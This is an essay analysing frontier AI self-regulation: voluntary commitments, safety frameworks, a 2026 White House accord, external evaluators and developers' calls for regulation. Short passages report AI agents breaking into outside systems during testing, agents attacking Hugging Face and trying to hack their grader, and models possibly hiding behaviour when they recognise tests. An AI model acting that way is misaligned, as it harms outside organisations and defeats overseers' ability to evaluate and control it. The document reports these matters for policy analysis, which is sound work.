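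Frontier AI easily meets the condition of having few companies. INPO had to gather 26 chief executives privately, while only six companies signed the White House accord. According to Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, already includes every major developer except xAI. But an American industry body can't discipline developers in China or people who retrain published models.

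AI companies only partly meet the shared-damage condition. A catastrophe would probably turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear utilities. A smaller failure could help rivals, because a customer who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to another the same day. A shared reputation is also an unreliable motive for safety. King and Lenox point out that overfishing directly hurts a fishing community, but a trade association can protect its members by improving their public image instead of fixing the problem.

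Inspecting AI companies would be harder than inspecting power plants. INPO can measure things such as workers' exposure to radiation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that AI's capabilities change too quickly for a check before release to stay current, and that experts disagree more about what to measure than they do in aviation or medicine. If AI companies copied INPO's teams, they would also have to let rivals' staff see their secrets. The National Commission raised this problem for oil companies, along with the fear that cooperation would lead to antitrust claims. In both respects AI is more like oil drilling than nuclear power. The oil industry set up a safety centre in 2011 but put it inside its main lobbying group, although the commission had wanted them kept separate.

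AI also lacks most of the sanctions that backed the successful schemes. NIH could withdraw grants, but frontier developers train their models mostly with private money. Nuclear plants need insurance and a licence, while US law requires neither for training a powerful model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI and argues that AI developers should face similar liability. The comparison is imperfect, because a 1957 law caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident.

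An evidence review published by the UK government finds that the threat of regulation can push companies to regulate themselves, but that monitoring may do more to improve results. Responsible Care fits this finding, since chemical companies feared new laws but made little progress on pollution while they assessed their own performance. The White House accord provides only weak monitoring and a weak threat of regulation for frontier AI in the United States.

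*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from aviation and nuclear power that industry groups can improve AI safety by drawing on companies' expertise and resources. This is reasonable, and the inspectors at INPO, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, were probably better than any the government could have hired. But both industries already had regulators that could ground planes or close plants, so their record doesn't show what industry groups would achieve without a regulator.

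The comparison with advanced AI fails most seriously because these other fields could recover from disasters and learn from them. INPO and Responsible Care were both set up after accidents that the rest of the industry survived and that investigators could explain. An advanced AI might also recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do, which a reactor can't. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence leaves no chance to recover, AI companies would have to set up a body like INPO without first having the kind of accident that persuaded nuclear utilities to create it. The biologists of 1974 did act before an accident, but they only had to pause a few kinds of experiment for seven months.

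## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check whether they kept them. Most companies kept the promises that were cheap or good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic, which score best in most comparisons, have also taken some costly precautions that no law required, but both have loosened some of their own rules.

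### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to tell governments and each other about risks, to guard their models' weights against theft, and to label AI-made images and sound. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

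In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

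The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta got 66.7% and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points for this, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Poor security matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Some of the zeros mean little, since a few signatories hardly build models of their own, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence on two of the three questions about weights, so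 the others could probably have said more.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made content, with an average of 92.2%. Those that make no image or sound models passed these questions automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 83.9%.

All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority.

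A score of 53% means that for almost half of the questions, the researchers could not find published evidence from the company that it had done what it promised. The companies may have kept more of their promises than the score suggests, since they had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. They may also have kept fewer, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

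The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already operated in ways that fit the commitments. Similarly, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, but the forum may attract companies that already care more about safety.

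OpenAI made a more easily checked promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for smaller amounts. Both of the team's leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

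### Danger levels, tests and promised responses

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more ambitious set of promises, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework has three parts: a level of ability that the company would consider dangerous, a way of testing whether a model has reached it, and a promise about what the company will do if it has. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

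Anthropic applied its safety framework when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The framework promised stronger precautions for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. In one of Anthropic's tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use the new model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic wasn't certain that the model had reached the danger level but could not rule this out, so it took the promised precautions. It added filters that block questions about such weapons and tightened its security against theft. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer.

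No law required either company to do this. They kept their word even though the filters cost money to run and sometimes block innocent questions from biologists. Putting both models on sale was consistent with the frameworks, which called for safeguards at that level, and the companies added them.

Other signatories did less. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, including all the leading American developers. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft by the deadline and said it would finish the framework within three months. It took six, and in the meantime xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model.

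Google met the deadline but was criticised over transparency. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety report only some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The Seoul text does not set a date by which a company must publish, so both sides could cite it in their favour.

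The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Asilomar principles, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, including their frameworks, handling of current harms and plans for controlling far more capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control superintelligence.

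The experts graded companies against what they thought safety required, which is often more than the companies had promised, so the grades don't directly measure compliance. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, which probably influenced the questions it asked. Even so, its top three companies also came top in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a different method and a different set of companies. The differences between careful and careless developers therefore seem real, and voluntary commitments haven't eliminated them.

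### Rules that bend when rivals don't follow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version that no longer tracks persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for users instead. It also added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

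To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its own safeguards can do less to prevent harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere.

Anthropic made a firmer promise when it introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, it would pause training until those measures were adequate. The October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger level without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025,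 eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to the systems that handle them.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest measures are now in the second group. Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals that outsiders could judge it by, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

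Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". The company had other reasons. It had hoped in 2023 that governments would turn such policies into law, but in the United States they mostly had not. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had reached a danger level. The highest level of security it had planned for, strong enough to stop the best-equipped governments from stealing a model, was probably unachievable for any company without a government's help.

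The last two reasons are good ones, because a promise can't protect people if nobody knows how to keep it. But Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, warned in the same article that without fixed danger levels, risk might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

One company's caution can reduce risk even when others are careless, which weakens the argument about rivals. In the invented race between two developers, a careful company facing a hasty rival still halved the risk of catastrophe. How much a real company's caution achieves depends on how capable its models are, and OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable in the world. If several companies have such clauses, the least careful could also lead the others to relax their rules. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the rival limits this, but both could still become less safe.

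These revisions also make it harder to say whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that withdraws a promise before having to act on it hasn't broken it and would count as compliant in a study, even though people who relied on the promise are worse off. Conversely, a company may still hold back after withdrawing its promise to do so. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

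Some states have now given the frameworks legal force. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain the change within 30 days.

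In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law. OpenAI had released a coding model that it rated as a high risk for hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra protections in case such a model acted against its makers' wishes. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections only for models that can also work by themselves for long periods. If the framework had been purely voluntary, OpenAI could have settled the question itself, but under the California law the state's attorney general can ask a court to decide.

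### The accord of September 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents under test at several companies broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. No company had promised that its models would never do this, and the disclosures were consistent with earlier promises to share information about risks. OpenAI's earlier conduct looks worse. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the breach that caused the most alarm. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing.

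By the end of September, the only reported consequences were ones the companies had imposed on themselves, such as OpenAI's delays to training. A court may add others. Duball describes a class-action lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. The suit relies on an ordinary state law, not on any promise the company made.

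President Trump's response was to invite the companies to the White House. On 29 September he signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, including Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of checks. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on the first dates for them, as Stan reports:

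| Layer | What each company is to do | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
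| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes a line of the accord that leaves open the possibility of making these measures legally binding later.

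The "morally binding" accord has no penalty or public enforcer, so Trump relied on the companies' self-interest. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". AI companies do have a lot to lose from a disaster, as nuclear utilities did, but the utilities also gave their inspectors the right to enter one another's plants. None of the accord's four layers lets one AI company inspect another.

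Trump also argued that the models were so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. Duball quotes him as saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This is similar to Yudkowsky's doubt in 2003 about whether officials could judge an AI's design. But it is an awkward argument for this accord, because the third layer depends on outsiders being able to inspect the models.

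Supporters see the accord as a sensible first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord positive in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, told NPR that it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, each called the accord "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he thought the work was finished.

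Critics objected that the language was vague and that the companies already took some of the steps or had already promised to. Both complaints are fair, though a promise to keep doing something useful has some value when companies have been weakening their frameworks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics would reduce the risks.

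After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that the next set be precise, fitted to each company's business, and open to public verification. The accord follows little of this advice. It doesn't define "robust" controls, and each company will write its own minimum standards. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, makes the same promises as companies whose main product is an AI model. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish them. The accord does call for an outside check on whether a company's controls work, which is more than the 2023 commitments did.

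The five signatories that had also signed in 2023 averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' study, well above the overall average. The sixth, xAI, had never signed the 2023 commitments, so its signature is a modest gain. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

Trump then created a task force to follow up. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Task force officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table. This was progress, since the original accord had no dates.

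The new dates are still not firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing some people and publishing a plan, before anyone had tested a single control.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. They are the fourth set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have made since 2023.

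### Models held back

Companies have also held back products they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before others exploited them. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing progress "sometimes" meant not training a model at all. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

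These decisions are the best evidence that self-regulation can restrain a frontier developer. Each one delayed income from a product the company had already paid to develop, and no one had ordered the company to do it. The timing of OpenAI's decision is somewhat suspicious, but OpenAI could have gotten good publicity more cheaply if that was all it wanted.

Holding back a release protects the public mainly against misuse by customers, and much less against a model that misbehaves inside the company. In the cases Mascellino describes, Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems from the environments where the company was evaluating them. A model can do that without being on sale. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers may even make the danger harder for outsiders to see, unless it gives some of them access.

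### Letting outsiders in

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of deception and misuse, then published what they found. The companies did police each other in this case, but each chose to take part, and the models they tested were already on the market.

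External evaluators' access improved a great deal in late 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They can study how the company works and what it does with unreleased models, without waiting for a finished product. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other external evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

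OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work internally. Each of the four works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some of these limits are reasonable. A report that described an unrepaired security flaw could help thieves, and companies have legitimate secrets. But readers can't see what a redaction hides, so they have to trust that the company removed only what it had to. An agreed scope creates a similar problem, because the worst risk may be one that nobody thought to include. Having METR at both companies helps a little, since its staff can notice when one company handles a danger much better than the other.

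These arrangements may already satisfy the accord's requirement for an external evaluator at two of the six signatories. The others could choose a less thorough evaluator, because the accord lets each company select its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, auditors certified companies' management systems, but this had no discernible effect on pollution. METR's staff seem better placed to avoid this because they can look at the models and the people training them as well as the paperwork.

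Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less power. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they report to a public authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. If its staff conclude that a model is dangerous, they can say so publicly, but Anthropic still decides whether to keep training it.

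## Why do many AI developers now ask to be regulated?

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, under which officials could block or reverse the release of a model that failed strict safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of November he wanted the government to be able to block training too, a power METR's staff don't have over Anthropic. Between June and November, the heads of other frontier developers and more than a thousand of their employees also called for limits on AI, though many of them asked for something much looser than a law.

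### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

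*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that the staff wanted the option to pause later and were not asking anyone to pause now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and now works at OpenAI. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Such a plan would need tools like Larsen and Dean's audited reports on computing power.

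The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. He also reproduces Andrew Trask's count, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough, because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed or may never have seen the letter, so it is poor evidence of what most staff think. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, so it is better evidence of their views.

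The letter also had management's support. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### From tools to laws

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow how fast they make their models more capable. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to use the extra time well. Those models couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. Opponents of a 30-year pause had also argued that people learn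 to control AI by studying capable systems, but Amodei uses this idea to argue for a short delay.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The attack became public in July. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

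Amodei wanted every frontier developer to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman said within hours that he agreed, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require companies to test frontier models and would let the government block unsafe ones.

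The next round of appeals came on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei's second essay outlined a US law that would limit, among other things, how fast companies may use AI to build its successors. He still opposed a complete pause. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

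The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. While Amodei mainly wants time to make AI safer, Altman and Brockman also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen).

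According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. It suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

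| Appeal | Request | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, 28 July | Tools for slowing automated AI research, should it become necessary | Not specified |
| Amodei, 12 September | Evaluators inside companies, common limits among democracies, then talks with authoritarian states | Companies at first, later governments |
| Amodei, 30 November | A US law on testing, audits and the pace of progress | The US government |
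| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people | Not specified |
| Hassabis, late November | A global pact to keep humans in control | Governments |

"Asking to be regulated" describes Amodei's November essay much better than OpenAI's memo, since a private agreement between companies could satisfy the memo. OpenAI had sounded firmer in June, when it wrote that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards under American leadership.

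### The reasoning behind the appeals

Most developers who ask for regulation make the same argument. A company that slows down alone loses its lead to a less careful rival. Companies can agree to slow down together, but they can't force anyone to join or to keep the agreement. A law binds all of them, including those that would refuse to agree. In Amodei's words, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

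In Gan's model, a single company that held back made a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), which is too strong. Anthropic's own delay in November would also have been pointless if acting alone did no good.

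The claim about agreements is sounder. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the White House accord. Competition law is another obstacle, as Amodei mentions in his September essay and OpenAI researcher Geoff Penington said when he signed the July letter. But Congress could remove that obstacle without regulating anyone, by letting rivals discuss safety limits.

A national law, like a private agreement, doesn't bind developers abroad. If one company's restraint is useless because its rivals carry on, one country's restraint should be useless too. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its supply of advanced chips, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. This may not work if the lead is small or chips get past the restrictions. The argument for regulation is stronger if restraint is treated as a matter of degree,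 because restraint achieves more as it covers more of the developers near the frontier, and a law in the country with most of those developers would cover many of them.

It also shows only that a law would apply to more companies. A mistaken rule would apply to all of them too, which was Yudkowsky's objection to regulation in 2001.

### What researchers say without their employers

The July letter had a much smaller predecessor, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that the companies' own governance structures could not fix this. They wanted their employers to stop silencing critics and to let staff report dangers anonymously. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Almost 90 times as many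 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, nearly all of them openly. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had also signed the 2024 letter. The earlier signatories took a greater personal risk, so their letter is stronger evidence of conviction, but only among very few people.

On 24 November 2026, Madison Mills reported for Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. VandeHei and Allen note that Amodei confirmed part of this six days later, when he announced Anthropic's delays. Mills gives no figure for "many", though, and frightened employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

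AI researchers as a whole appear less alarmed, though the survey data are older. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But when asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

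In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The 524 who replied, 17% of those asked, had the most trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and very little trust in national militaries.

With response rates this low, people who care about the subject may be overrepresented. Neither survey measured support for a particular law, and both took place before AI agents could attack other companies. Opinion may have shifted a great deal since. Even so, the July letter is not a vote of the profession. Its signatories work where the pressure to hurry is greatest, and they may know more about that pressure than university researchers do.

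### What the companies stand to gain

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, connects the September appeals with the companies' plans to sell shares and with the approaching midterm elections. Another version of the article, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook. He thinks the largest companies are presenting themselves as the safest investment in order to build a "moat" that smaller competitors can't cross.

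In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) describes a related suspicion, that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies would preserve their lead. White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning it would make regulation serve the companies being regulated. Endorsements can also involve commercial interests, since Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

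Anthropic may well prefer a statute, even a strict one, to government orders that can come without warning. Two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for the power to block models, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

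The companies' lobbying, particularly OpenAI's, gives critics more evidence. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that such rules belonged in federal law. In 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million that year to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws, and the next year he co-wrote the memo on limiting superintelligence.

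Anthropic has been more consistent, but until recently it asked for much less. It wanted California's legislators to remove a new state agency from SB 1047 and to restrict the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, the subject of *In 10 years, all bets are off*, and Anthropic supported the milder California law that took effect in 2026. In February 2026, it also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

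The companies answer the charge by pointing to their record and conduct. A spokesperson for Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson cited its pause in training its most advanced models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes the stronger demands of June 2026 to the speed of events, and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Lawfare notes that he has also argued that rules should exempt small companies that are not working at the frontier. This protects a start-up with a modest model but does less for a rival that is about to reach the frontier and would face the same costs as the leading companies with far less revenue.

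A developer can sincerely want regulation and also stand to gain from it. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also help his business in the long run. The talk of a slowdown caused a dip in global markets the following Monday, so investors did not simply welcome it. A limit on the pace of progress would hold back the leading companies more than an audit requirement would, unless the same law also stopped others from catching up.

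Some of the companies' statements deserve more trust than others. The claim that their models are dangerously powerful is close to an advertisement. Their admission that they can't be relied on to slow down by themselves is more credible, because legislators and rivals can use it against them and it undermines the argument for leaving AI companies alone. The admission also partly serves their interests, since it gives them an excuse to keep racing until someone else acts. But people at competing companies describe the same pressure to keep racing, including employees who have little to gain from a stock market listing that their statements could endanger, and their account fits the companies' behaviour.

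The appeals are therefore good evidence for Hibbard's claim that goodwill is not enough. He had expected a public movement to force regulation on the owners of AI, and some of those owners are now asking for it. The appeals are much weaker evidence that an agency would succeed. People who run AI companies learn about competition between them, but not whether officials can tell a safe model from an unsafe one or whether Congress can write a sensible rule.

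### Researchers who are not persuaded

Some researchers think the appeals don't go nearly far enough. In a critique quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected to the July letter's opening statement that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also saw little use in "security measures" against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz answered that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures, which is probably true but doesn't make the request adequate. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September and called for a pause, which the company's chief executive still rejects.

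Others think the companies are drawing attention to the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction distracts from current harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Her complaint is about priorities, so it doesn't contradict the argument about competition. If anything, it is a reason for laws that cover more than the companies have asked for.

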